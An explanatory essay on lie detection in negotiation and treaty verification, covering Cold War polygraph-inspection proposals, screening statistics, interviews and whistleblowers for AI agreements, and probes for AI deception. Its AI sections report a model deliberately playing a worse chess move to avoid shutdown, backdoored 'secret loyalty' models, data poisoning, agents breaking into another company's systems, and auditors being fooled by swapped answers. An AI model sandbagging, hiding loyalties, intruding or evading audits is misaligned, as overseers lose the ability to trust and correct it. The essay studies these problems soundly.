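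Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's observers were outsiders who could earn a bonus of up to $5 for a correct guess. None of the contestants saw a flag or knew that an algorithm would evaluate them. The study therefore shows that an algorithm can improve people's predictions, but not that it would have made the contestants more willing to share.

### From small games to business and diplomacy

The Caltech experiments are hard to apply to large deals because one wrong reading could cost an honest participant a lot of money. Players in the scanner were paid based on their average result over 50 rounds, which evened out much of the luck, but a company may make only one such deal. If the amounts were in millions and the readings were 60 percent accurate, a company that honestly said a shared project was worth $1 million to it would have a 40 percent chance of owing $30 million before the final adjustment.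 Few boards would agree to that, even if their company would come out slightly ahead on average.

The game show suggests that people still cooperate when thousands of pounds are at stake, though contestants stole somewhat more often when the prize was larger. They may have cooperated more than people would in a private negotiation, because their friends and employers could see them break a promise on television.

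Companies that have traded for years know each other's past behavior and have future business to lose, so a detector would add less to their relationship than to a first deal between strangers. Professional negotiators may also be better than students at misleading people, and no experiment here tested them.

Governments face the free-rider problem when allies share the cost of defense, since each can gain by understating how much it values the alliance. In the laboratory, the researchers set the rules and could take the payments out of the players' earnings. But if a brain scan of a defense minister did not match what she had said, nobody could make her government pay billions of dollars as a result. It is also unclear whose brain to scan, because a government's willingness to pay depends on its cabinet, its parliament and the next election.

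## Could questioning officials verify an arms control treaty?

Questioning officials with a lie detector could help verify an arms control treaty if many of them would know about a violation. If only a few knew, a detector as accurate as today's would probably miss it, because the few real alarms would be hard to tell from the false ones. American researchers worked out the idea between 1956 and 1962 and called it knowledge detection. Governments chose satellites and site visits instead, but the idea has recently reappeared in proposals for international agreements on AI.

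### Searching people instead of places

Lewis Bohn first proposed questioning officials to verify an arms control treaty in January 1956, in a memorandum for RAND, an American research institute. The United States wanted inspectors to see Soviet factories, missile sites and test grounds before it would agree to limit nuclear weapons, but Soviet leaders would accept far fewer visits than the Americans thought necessary. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes how inspectors could get around this by looking for violations "in people, not in places," as a supplement to ordinary inspection.

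*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a Pentagon-funded study that was secret when it was finished in 1962, describes how inspectors could verify a treaty by questioning officials. They would regularly question some of the scientists, officers and politicians whose jobs would bring them news of a troop movement, a new weapon or a nuclear test, probably choosing them at random. If the answers suggested a violation, the inspectors would ask to visit a particular place. This would let each side make fewer visits and be just as confident that the other was complying.

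Questioning could also uncover things that leave little or no physical trace, such as plans for next year or a weapon that exists only as a design. The physicist Bernard Feld, writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), pointed out that site visits and factory records were poor ways to find early research, or weapons that a country had hidden before the treaty began. An official who had helped to hide weapons would still remember where they were.

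In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) proposed "inspection by the people," in which a treaty would oblige the whole population to report violations to an international agency that would protect them. In surveys in six countries, the share of people who said they would report a secret weapons project in their own country ranged from 50 percent in Britain to 83 percent in Japan. There was no such survey in the Soviet Union, and Melman doubted that one would mean much, since people there could not safely disagree with their government.

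Gerard (1961), in *To prevent another world war*, proposed using lie detection to reassure the other side rather than to catch violations. Whenever leading politicians spoke officially for their country, in private negotiations or in public, technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would test whether they were telling the truth. A statesman could also volunteer for a test when he wanted the world to believe him.

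Orlansky took the inspection idea seriously but found very little evidence that lie detectors worked. The Department of Defense had given about 200,000 polygraph tests in ten years without collecting the data needed to show whether they worked. He recommended spending about $500,000 a year on research, including studies of how culture and politics would affect tests under a treaty. By comparison, Finkelstein (1962) reports in *Arms inspection* that the Pentagon had budgeted $60 million in a single year for research on detecting nuclear explosions.

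### Lying for one's country

Orlansky doubted that a polygraph would work on leaders who misled foreigners because they thought their country's interests required it. An official who regards such a lie as his duty might feel no guilt about it. Orlansky also thought the test could fail when the examiner and the person being tested had different ideas of right and wrong.

Guilt may matter less than this suggests, since the polygraph usually catches volunteers in mock crimes, who lie on instruction and have little to feel guilty about. An official covering up a violation would also have much more to fear from being caught. But nobody has measured the polygraph's accuracy on diplomats or weapons scientists.

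False alarms may be the greater danger, because honest people who expect to be disbelieved can react like liars. An honest official would also know that a bad result could cause an international crisis and perhaps make his own government suspect him of leaking.

A government could also train its officials to beat the test. Orlansky describes an experiment by Joseph Kubis in which examiners used a polygraph to work out which number a person had secretly chosen. They were right 75 to 80 percent of the time. When people tensed their feet or thought of something exciting at the right moments, the examiners' accuracy fell to 20 percent. People using these techniques could lead the examiner to a decoy number in 55 to 70 percent of cases. Orlansky judged that Soviet scientists knew at least as much about this technology as American ones. He thought new sensors might catch trained liars until the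 other side learned about the sensors.

### Officials who don't know

Even a perfect detector can't get a secret from someone who doesn't know it. As Orlansky points out, leaders would not need to lie if their government kept them ignorant of important developments. A foreign minister could sincerely deny that a hidden missile factory existed if the army had never told him about it.

This particularly weakens Gerard's proposal, because a government can choose who speaks for it. It could send an ambassador who knew nothing, have him pass a test in public, and gain more trust than it would have without the test. Bohn's method is less vulnerable because inspectors would also question engineers and military officers.

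How well a government can keep a violation secret depends on what the treaty forbids. Melman estimated that it would take 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major country, and that making them would require 40,000 to 80,000 years of labor. A government could not do that without involving thousands of people. Portnoy (1971) argues in *Arms Control Procedure* that if a treaty left each side with more than a thousand missiles, only a huge secret program could upset the balance. If a treaty abolished nuclear weapons altogether, however, a small group of scientists and politicians might evade it by assembling three or four bombs that fit in suitcases.

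Many of the people involved might not understand what they were making. Melman notes that workers in American industry often produced parts without knowing what they were for, and Portnoy thought this would be a bigger problem still in the Soviet Union, where even high officials might know only some of the facts. A machinist who had made a valve for a banned missile could truthfully say that he knew of no violation. Inspectors might do better to ask him about the valve's size and strength and then work out its purpose themselves.

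Inspectors would also need to know whom to question. Feld suggested keeping a census of specialists, so that inspectors would notice if many physicists suddenly disappeared from ordinary research. But he warned that a government could recruit students still unknown to outsiders straight into secret laboratories. Inspectors would therefore need university records as well as a list of prominent scientists.

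Officials can also be sincerely wrong. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They reported that Saddam Hussein had surprised his generals in late 2002 by telling them that Iraq had none. If inspectors had tested one of these generals before then, he might have said that Iraq had such weapons and passed. A general who wrongly believed that his country had destroyed all its weapons would also pass when he said so. Questioning several people independently would help if they had learned about the weapons in different ways, but it would add little if they had all heard the same rumor.

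### Does searching a group require less accuracy?

Orlansky argued that knowledge detection could work with a less accurate detector than a criminal case would need. A court has to decide whether a person is guilty, while an arms inspector only needs a lead, and suspicious reactions from several people might justify a visit to a site. A needless inspection also does less harm than a wrongful conviction.

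To test this claim, suppose inspectors question 200 officials, each of whom denies knowing about a violation. If there is no violation, every flag is a false alarm. If there is one and *k* of the officials know about it, some of the flags will be correct. Write *n* for the number of officials questioned, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then:

**expected extra flags = k × (h − f)**

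**standard deviation of the number of flags if nobody knows = √(n × f × (1 − f))**

The standard deviation measures how much the number of flags typically varies by chance. The inspectors can recognize a violation only if the extra flags clearly exceed this variation.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags if nobody knows | Standard deviation | Flags if 10 know | Flags if 100 know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
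| AI system reading text (average) | 74% | 26% | 52 | 6 | 57 | 100 |
| Polygraph (laboratory) | 78% | 22% | 44 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Better detector | 95% | 5% | 10 | 3 | 19 | 100 |

When half the officials know about the violation, even the weakest detector in the table makes it obvious, producing 100 flags instead of 52. When only 10 know, that detector produces about five extra flags, which is less than the usual variation. In the same case, the better detector produces 19 flags instead of 10, an increase of about three standard deviations.

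The inspectors also have to decide how many flags justify demanding a visit. Suppose they set the number so that only about 2 percent of honest countries would exceed it by chance. With the AI system, they would need 65 flags and would catch a violation known to 10 officials only about 11 percent of the time. With the better detector, they would need 17 flags and would catch it about 80 percent of the time.

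Orlansky is therefore right only when a secret is widely shared. He also suggested that inspectors could make up for a weak detector by questioning more people, but that works only if the additional people are as likely to know the secret. If 5 percent of officials know it, however many are questioned, inspectors using the AI system would need to question nearly 3,000 to get as clear a result as the better detector gives with 200. If the same 10 people are the only ones who know, questioning more officials makes the secret harder to detect. With 1,000 officials, the better detector would produce about 50 false alarms, give or take 7, and nine extra flags would no longer stand out.

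These figures hold only if the inspectors know exactly how often honest officials in that country set off the detector. With the AI system, a false alarm rate of 28.4 percent instead of 26 percent would produce as many extra flags as a violation known to 10 people. A tense week in international relations could easily raise the rate by that much. To allow for this, inspectors could also ask the same officials about an invented site and compare the reactions. An official who is nervous about every accusation should react to both questions.

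Training could defeat the method. If the 10 officials who knew the secret learned to answer so that the detector flagged them no more often than truthful officials, there would be no extra flags, however many people the inspectors questioned. A government that could keep a secret to 10 people could probably also train them.

### What governments used instead

Portnoy wrote in 1971 that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored these ideas since they first appeared. Doubts about accuracy were one reason to avoid them, but the Soviet Union also had strong reasons to refuse. According to Finkelstein, its military strength and political system depended on secrecy far more than the West's did. During the trial of an American spy-plane pilot, a senior Soviet judge called lie detectors "loathesome to our legal ideals." Orlansky's own study found no evidence that Soviet leaders would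 prefer questioning to site visits.

Questioning can be more intrusive than a visit. An inspector at a missile base sees only that base, while a general may know dozens of other secrets, and his government could not be sure that the questions would be limited to the treaty. The two sides could agree on a short list of yes or no questions, such as "Do you know of any missiles outside the declared sites?" This would reveal less than a tour of the country. But if an official failed the test, inspectors would still need to find the missiles, and the government would again be arguing about visits.

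Satellite photography avoided much of this argument because it didn't require anyone's permission. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 account from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains how the Soviet Union came to accept it. At first the Soviet Union considered it as illegal as the flight of the American spy plane it had shot down in 1960. It dropped the objection without explanation in 1963, probably because it had realized that its own satellites were just as useful. The United States made this easier by not admitting until 1978 that it was photographing Soviet territory.

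The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, made the arrangement more formal. Each side could use its own "national technical means" to check that the other was complying, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means. The treaty never defined the phrase, so neither government had to list its spying methods.

SIPRI suggests that satellites also gained acceptance because they were hard to interfere with. A country could block their view only by attacking them or going to great lengths to hide its weapons. The radio signals that missiles send during test flights were much easier to protect, and the Soviet Union began encrypting them in the mid-1970s. Officials are like the radio signals, because their government can brief them, train them or keep them away from inspectors.

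Governments took longer to accept site visits. *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, an American study written before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, notes that most American proposals since the Second World War had included some inspection, but most of the final treaties left it out because it was intrusive. By 1991, on-site inspection had become a regular feature of arms control agreements, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A visit has an advantage over a lie detector result because both governments can examine the same missile or count the same launchers instead of trusting an inference from somebody's pulse. They may still disagree about what the treaty allows.

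Inspectors question people, though without lie detectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. In Iraq, a 2002 UN Security Council resolution also let inspectors interview scientists in private, inside or outside the country, and take the scientists' families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council in March 2003 that 10 of the 38 people asked for private interviews had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He added that it was difficult to rule out pressure on interviewees inside Iraq.

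A lie detector would not have solved that problem, because the inspectors first needed people to talk. A refusal was also weak evidence of a hidden weapon, because a scientist with nothing to reveal might still refuse for fear that his government would suspect him of revealing something. Unlike a yes or no test, an ordinary interview can produce details for inspectors to check, such as a date, a supplier or a colleague's name.

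### Staff interviews in proposals for AI agreements

Some researchers want governments to agree to limit the development of advanced AI. Such an agreement would face the problem that Feld described in 1960. Inspectors can look for large data centers, but research may leave little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips to produce about half the new methods behind two leading AI models. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Inspectors may therefore have to rely on the people who do the research.

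*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips. Three depend on equipment. The other three depend on people, namely whistleblowers, interviewed staff and national intelligence agencies, and governments could introduce them quickly because they need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart similarly rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They propose that international inspectors hold the interviews in neutral places and guarantee the safety of the people they question.

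Interviews are feasible, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie. Interviews might expose contradictions between coworkers' accounts, and better lie detectors might help. But the researchers worry that governments would abuse such detectors, so they deliberately leave lie detection off their list of research priorities.

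Scher is more willing to use lie detection. He proposes funding research on it and using it to test researchers and officials who are likely to know about secret projects. He accepts that nobody has shown the polygraph to be reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. He ranks lie detection seventh of eight ways to find or prevent such projects, with whistleblowers first and interviews fourth.

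The value of a weak lie detector depends on how many people inspectors test. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Suppose inspectors question 10,000 of them, 50 of whom work on a secret project. A detector with 74 percent accuracy on both lies and truths would flag about 2,624 people, only 37 of whom would be involved. It would flag about 2,600 if there were no project, and that count would typically vary by about 44 by chance, so inspectors could not tell from the 24 extra flags that a project existed. At 95 percent accuracy, they would have 545 people to investigate, about 9 percent of whom would be involved. The weaker detector would be more useful for deciding whom to question again among a few people already linked to a project by other evidence.

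One whistleblower with documents can be enough to expose a violation, so false alarms are less of a problem than they are in lie detection. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 18 percent. If 287 know, it is 94 percent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, according to Baker and colleagues, and Google listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a government that frightened one employee would probably frighten the rest.

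Scher suggests encouraging whistleblowers with money and with asylum for their families. His model is an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards could attract false reports, and Portnoy warned that a government might send some deliberately to overwhelm the inspectors. The European Commission on Human Rights had rejected about 95 percent of individuals' complaints without asking the governments concerned to respond. An AI inspectorate would need a similar way to dismiss weak claims quickly, and it could check the better ones against chip purchases and computer records.

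Proposals for AI agreements also keep the older methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each do their own verification alongside an international body. It borrows the 1972 missile treaty's language on national technical means, including the promise not to interfere with them.

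Interviews and whistleblowing would both be less effective against a small, carefully chosen team, and AI could make such teams more common. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still need to know, such as the organization's leaders and the staff who build and maintain its data centers. But a data center technician may know as little about the research as Melman's factory workers knew about their missiles, so inspectors may also need to question the AI systems.

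## Could AI negotiators be checked for honesty?

People could test an AI negotiator in ways they cannot test a person. They could copy it, ask the copies the same question in different circumstances, and examine the calculations behind the answers. Detectors that use these methods do well on the kinds of lie in their training data but much worse on new kinds, so they cannot yet reliably show whether a negotiator is honest. Rivals would also have to trust each other's AI systems, and even an honest system can repeat a lie its owner told it.

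### How AI systems might negotiate

Forethought, a research organization that studies how society could handle advanced AI, has proposed several ways for AI to help people reach and keep agreements. In its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, each side would have an AI delegate that learns what its owner wants and negotiates for them. The delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator, which would receive confidential information from both sides, keep it private and look for deals both would like. An organization both sides trust would run the mediator. When more was at stake, the mediator might run on published code protected by cryptography.

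A similar system could check whether the two sides keep their agreement. They would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would go through one side's confidential data and report only its answers and whether it thought it had seen everything relevant. Its operator would then delete the data. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors, because governments might trust them not to leak what they saw. That would address one objection to questioning officials about a treaty, that inspectors could learn unrelated secrets.

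Forethought does not expect everyone to be honest with the mediator. Results like Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem imply that misstating one's position will sometimes help unless the mediator gives up many good deals. Forethought's aim is a system in which lying seldom helps, or people can't easily tell when it would. It also says nobody can yet make such systems secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, or ensure that a delegate serves its owner's real interests instead of just pleasing its owner. It suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

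A reliable lie detector could remove the gain from lying, but it would have to work on both delegates and the people who instruct them.

### What copying makes possible

A tester can restart an AI delegate from the same point as often as she likes, change one thing and compare the results. She can't do this with a human diplomat, who remembers her first answer when she hears the same question again.

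To establish whether a model is lying, researchers compare its answers to the same questions under neutral conditions and under pressure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic. In one case, a model acting as a strong chess player found the winning move. When the researchers told it that playing too well would get it shut down, it chose a worse move and stuck to it when challenged. The contradiction suggests that the model knew the better move and was hiding it.

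The same approach could work in a negotiation. The mediator could copy the seller's delegate, including its instructions, and ask the copy for the seller's lowest price with no buyer present. If the delegate told the buyer that the lowest price was higher, the mediator would have evidence of a lie.

A model can give contradictory answers without lying. The wording of a question can change an answer by chance, and a model playing a character may not represent its lines as lies. When Hopkins and colleagues had another AI system review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

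A further difficulty is that models trained to make false statements may not be lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words by reflex. They examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements were false.

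### How a detector examines a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple program that looks for signs of lying in those numbers. To build one, researchers record the numbers from one layer while the model gives answers they have labeled as lies or honest. In one of the simplest versions, they average the numbers for each group and subtract:

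**d = average for lies − average for honest answers**

To score a new answer, the probe uses the numbers in *d* as weights for the answer's own numbers, *z*, as the simple text-based detectors for human lies do:

**score = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …**

A probe uses numbers from inside the model, so it might catch a lie that the wording doesn't reveal.

Access to the model's internal numbers helps, at least with familiar lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four language models. With 3,000 labeled answers, the average accuracy index was 0.90 without access to the model's layers and 0.98 with access to the layer nearest the output. Access to each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company might therefore be able to help an auditor a good deal without revealing its whole model.

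Researchers can also train a model to report its own lies. They show it a conversation that ends with "Did you lie?" and train it to answer correctly. Or they can skip the training and ask a second model to check the conversation for lies, perhaps along with the reasoning the first model wrote before answering.

### Lies unlike those in the training data

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four language models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes did little better than guessing on most of these datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

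In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question that they can answer, so a lie and an honest denial can be the same sentence. One probe had an accuracy index of 0.12 on this dataset, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. Negotiators often make similar denials, such as "I don't know whether my client would accept less."

Hopkins and colleagues tested the same weakness by leaving whole types of lie out of the training data. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings, including false factual claims, flattery and pretended inability. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to report lies using half the types, and tested them on the other half. On the new types, the trained models were barely better than the same models without this training. Adding more variety to the training data did not help.

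Two other studies from 2026 found similar drops. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on lies that models were instructed to tell and tested them on lies that arose in other ways. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide things such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that their denials were lies and not mistakes. The table gives both studies' results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

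| Study | Detector | Familiar kinds of lie | New kinds of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | Model trained to report its lies | Index of 0.95 | Index of 0.70–0.75 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Probe | Index of 0.99 | Index of 0.67 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Two probes and a classifier based on word probabilities | 81–85% balanced accuracy | 50–65% balanced accuracy |

On the standard statistical model, a detector with an index of 0.99 can catch 95 percent of lies with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, while one with an index of 0.67 can catch 62 percent with a false alarm rate of 38 percent. Two companies that used the first detector in a contract like the painter's would need a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain from cheating. If their delegates then told a new kind of lie and the index fell to 0.67, the penalty would have to be about four times the gain, and the companies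 might not find this out until someone had cheated.

Like detectors for human lies, detectors for AI lies can learn quirks of their examples instead of signs of lying. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector meant to recognize deliberate underperformance in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. It had learned to recognize which model produced the text, so it caught 89 percent of cases when the examples came from different models but only 2 percent when they all came from the same model.

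Disobedience may be another false clue to lying, and it would matter especially for delegates. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model sums in which the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. On Meta's Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below chance, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. Such a probe might judge a delegate honest when it was lying on its owner's instructions.

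Better training data can correct this fault. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model could follow its instructions only by giving a false answer. This probe had an index of 0.98 on a separate test in which the model played characters such as a flat-earther, but they expect that other misleading clues remain.

Larger models also offer some hope. One large model that Hopkins and colleagues tested had an index of 0.98 to 0.99 when they asked it about lies without any special training. But some of the conversations included the instructions that had led to the lie, and a rival would normally keep those instructions secret. Cooney and colleagues found that an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82 percent balanced accuracy on the trained lies, far better than the probes. The judge did well partly because the researchers had chosen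 models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A delegate's reasoning would also contain its owner's secrets, so only a trusted mediator could use this method.

For now, nobody can measure how well a detector catches unlabeled lies. Even tests on whole types of lie left out of training may overestimate how many it catches if real lies differ more from the training data than the test lies do. Strict thresholds don't make detectors reliable either. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1 percent of honest answers, none caught more than 47 percent of the lies. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, only about a third of the statements the best detector flagged would be lies.

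Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tests. If a detector flagged an AI negotiator's statement, that could be a reason to ask for documents, but passing the test would not be a good reason to skip them.

### Why rivals would distrust each other's models

Even if the United States and China could detect every lie that an AI system told, they would still have to agree on which system should run the test or mediate between them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that neither country could safely rely on a model supplied by the other, because the model might behave well in every test and then change sides when it received a particular code word.

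If both countries had equally advanced technology, each could train its own adviser. The difficult case is a negotiation between a country that leads in AI and one that is behind. The country that is behind can't judge the leader's model well, and the leader may refuse to hand the model over because its lead is a large part of its bargaining power. Shulman compared the problem to checking Windows for secret entry points, where a foreign government might find one but couldn't be sure it had found them all.

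Researchers now call this problem a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a case where someone has intentionally made a model advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), people can already train simple versions into openly available models, and audits that examine only a model's answers can miss them.

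The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both countries could inspect all the data used to train the model, then repeat the training and check that they got the same result. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, because people have hidden deliberate flaws in software whose code anyone could read. Flaws could also be hidden in training data, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers how an attacker might tamper with that data to create a secret loyalty in a model.

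Repeating the training would show that the leader had disclosed the real data and hadn't altered the model afterwards. But if the data contained something harmful that the inspectors had missed, the second model would have the same fault. The other country would also end up with a copy of the leader's model, which the leader wanted to avoid. Shulman did think records of how developers built a model would help, because a cheat would have to keep more of the story consistent.

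Companies may not allow even that much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A company would probably give a rival government's inspectors less access than these researchers had.

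Inspectors would also need to know that the answers they saw came from the model they were inspecting. Using small models that sorted data into two classes, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly replaced a model's answer with a response to a different question. Probes that saw only the final answers could not detect the switch, and those that saw every layer reached an average index of only about 0.69.

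### Cross-examination by a weaker model

Shulman suggested having a weaker model that the other country trusts cross-examine the stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so the weaker model might catch errors and contradictions that it could not have avoided itself. The two countries could also require the stronger model to announce its predictions before an experiment, which both sides could watch on video.

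A contest in July 2026 tested part of this idea. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The teams could use a trusted judge model with only 9 billion. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, had the judge answer each question before it was given the larger model's reply. The judge then split the reply into separate claims and decided whether the reply was deceptive. This method had an index of 0.93 on the contest's validation data, and adding information from inside the larger model raised it only to 0.945.

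These results suggest that a weaker model can catch a stronger one lying, but many of the lies were about facts the judge could know, such as the capital of Honduras. EleutherAI then tested judges on 120 conversations in which a model always replied that it didn't know the answer. Three judges could still partly tell the lies from the honest replies, with indexes of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they assumed that the other model knew what they knew. The judge did no better than chance when a denial was about the model itself and there was no outside fact to check.

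The judge would have the same problem with a seller's lowest price. Cross-examination therefore looks more useful for checking whether a proposed safety measure would work than for learning how much the other side would pay for it.

### An honest delegate can repeat a lie

Even a perfect detector for AI lies would test only whether a delegate says what it believes. Suppose the piano's seller would accept as little as $400 and the buyer would pay up to $600, but they tell their delegates that their limits are $517 and $483. Both delegates believe these figures and pass them on to the mediator, which confirms that the delegates are honest and finds no possible deal. The seller and buyer lose the same $200 between them that they would have lost by exaggerating in person.

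The mediator could ask each delegate whether it had any reason to doubt its instructions. That would expose an owner who had told the delegate her real limit in an earlier conversation, but a careful owner would never do so. A confidential auditor might find a company's limit in its emails or board minutes, but the piano buyer would probably need a detector that works on the seller herself to learn her limit.

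## What happens when people trust a detector too much?

People who trust a lie detector too much stop checking on partners who pass, and they turn against honest partners who fail. Either mistake can leave them worse off than if they had no detector. In experiments, some people follow an algorithm's accusations almost without question, while others reject accusations that are usually right. Overestimating a detector can also make people more honest, but the effect probably won't last long among those with the most to hide.

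### Canceling inspections after a pass

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country is secretly breaking a treaty. Its negotiator, who would know, says that it isn't. A detector that is right about 74 percent of lies and 74 percent of true statements judges him truthful. The chance that his country is cheating is then:

**(0.1 × 0.26) / (0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.74) = 3.8%**

This is a useful reduction. But a government that thinks the detector is 99 percent accurate will put the chance at 0.1 percent, which is over thirty times too low. It will also treat a failed test as much stronger evidence of lying than it is.

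| Detector's verdict | Actual chance that the country is cheating | Chance according to someone who thinks the detector is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Deceptive | 24% | 92% |

Suppose undetected cheating would do $100 million of damage, and a round of inspections costs $1 million and always finds cheating in time. Inspecting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of cheating is above 1 percent. A government with no detector therefore inspects, and so does a government that understands its detector, even after a pass, because the chance of cheating is still 3.8 percent.

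The government that believes the detector is 99 percent accurate cancels the inspections after every pass. It spends an average of only $0.3 million on inspections but loses an average of $2.6 million to undetected cheating, so its total costs are nearly three times what they would be without the detector. The other country may also notice that a pass now ends the inspections, so it would have a 26 percent chance of getting away with cheating. If that raised the chance of cheating from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that a country that passes is cheating would be 8 percent.

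A failed test could end the treaty. If the government withdrew whenever the detector flagged its partner, about three in four withdrawals would be from a treaty the partner was keeping.

In *Polygraph testing too flawed for security screening*, a press release on the National Research Council's 2003 review, the National Academies warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could give American security agencies a false sense of security and lead officials to neglect other precautions.

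### A spy who passed twice

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how both tests went wrong.

In 1986 Ames reacted on the polygraph when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet operations and was worried that somebody might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, asked the questions again and passed him. When the FBI reviewed the charts in 1993, it found that nobody had resolved that reaction, and also saw signs of deception in his responses to questions about disclosing secrets.

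By 1991 the CIA had good reason to suspect Ames. A colleague had reported that he was living beyond his means, and investigators had found no mortgage on his $540,000 house, although he earned less than $70,000 a year. They wanted him to take a polygraph but waited for his next routine test so as not to alert him. The examiners knew his finances were in question, but they asked only the standard financial questions. They also didn't see the results of a new background investigation, in which one co-worker had said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. Ames reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners, so the examiner stopped the test. Four days later a different examiner passed him.

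The pass made the investigators less suspicious of Ames. They also had a report, based on very little information, that seemed to confirm his story that his money came from his wife's family. That autumn they paused the inquiry. They returned to his finances in 1992 and found that many of his bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official.

The polygraph was therefore only one of several reasons for the delay, and it did not cause the worst losses, because Ames had betrayed about ten of the most important Soviet sources in June 1985, before either test. But the investigators already had the evidence of unexplained money that eventually exposed him, and his passing a polygraph test made them less eager to pursue it.

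Several polygraph examiners told the CIA's inspector general that they blamed Ames's examiners, not the method. They thought the examiners had been too friendly, so Ames did not fear detection and his body did not react properly. If they are right, the value of a pass depended on the examiner's manner that day, which investigators relying on the result could not judge.

The polygraph also helped direct suspicion at the wrong person. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee who had trouble getting through polygraph tests and was spending more than their salary. The extra money came from a spouse's inheritance. The investigation took a year, occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost sources, and found no connection to them. The CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations, while Ames, whose story about family money was false, kept his access.

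### An engineer who lost his clearance

David Tenenbaum, a US Army engineer who worked on vehicle armor, lost his access to secrets after a polygraph test in February 1997. He was an Orthodox Jew who spoke Hebrew and worked with Israeli officials, and colleagues had reported him as a possible spy, though some later withdrew or softened their statements. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008), the examiner reported that Tenenbaum had admitted giving Israel classified information over ten years. Tenenbaum denied saying this. Nobody had recorded or observed the session, and the examiner's handwritten notes no longer exist.

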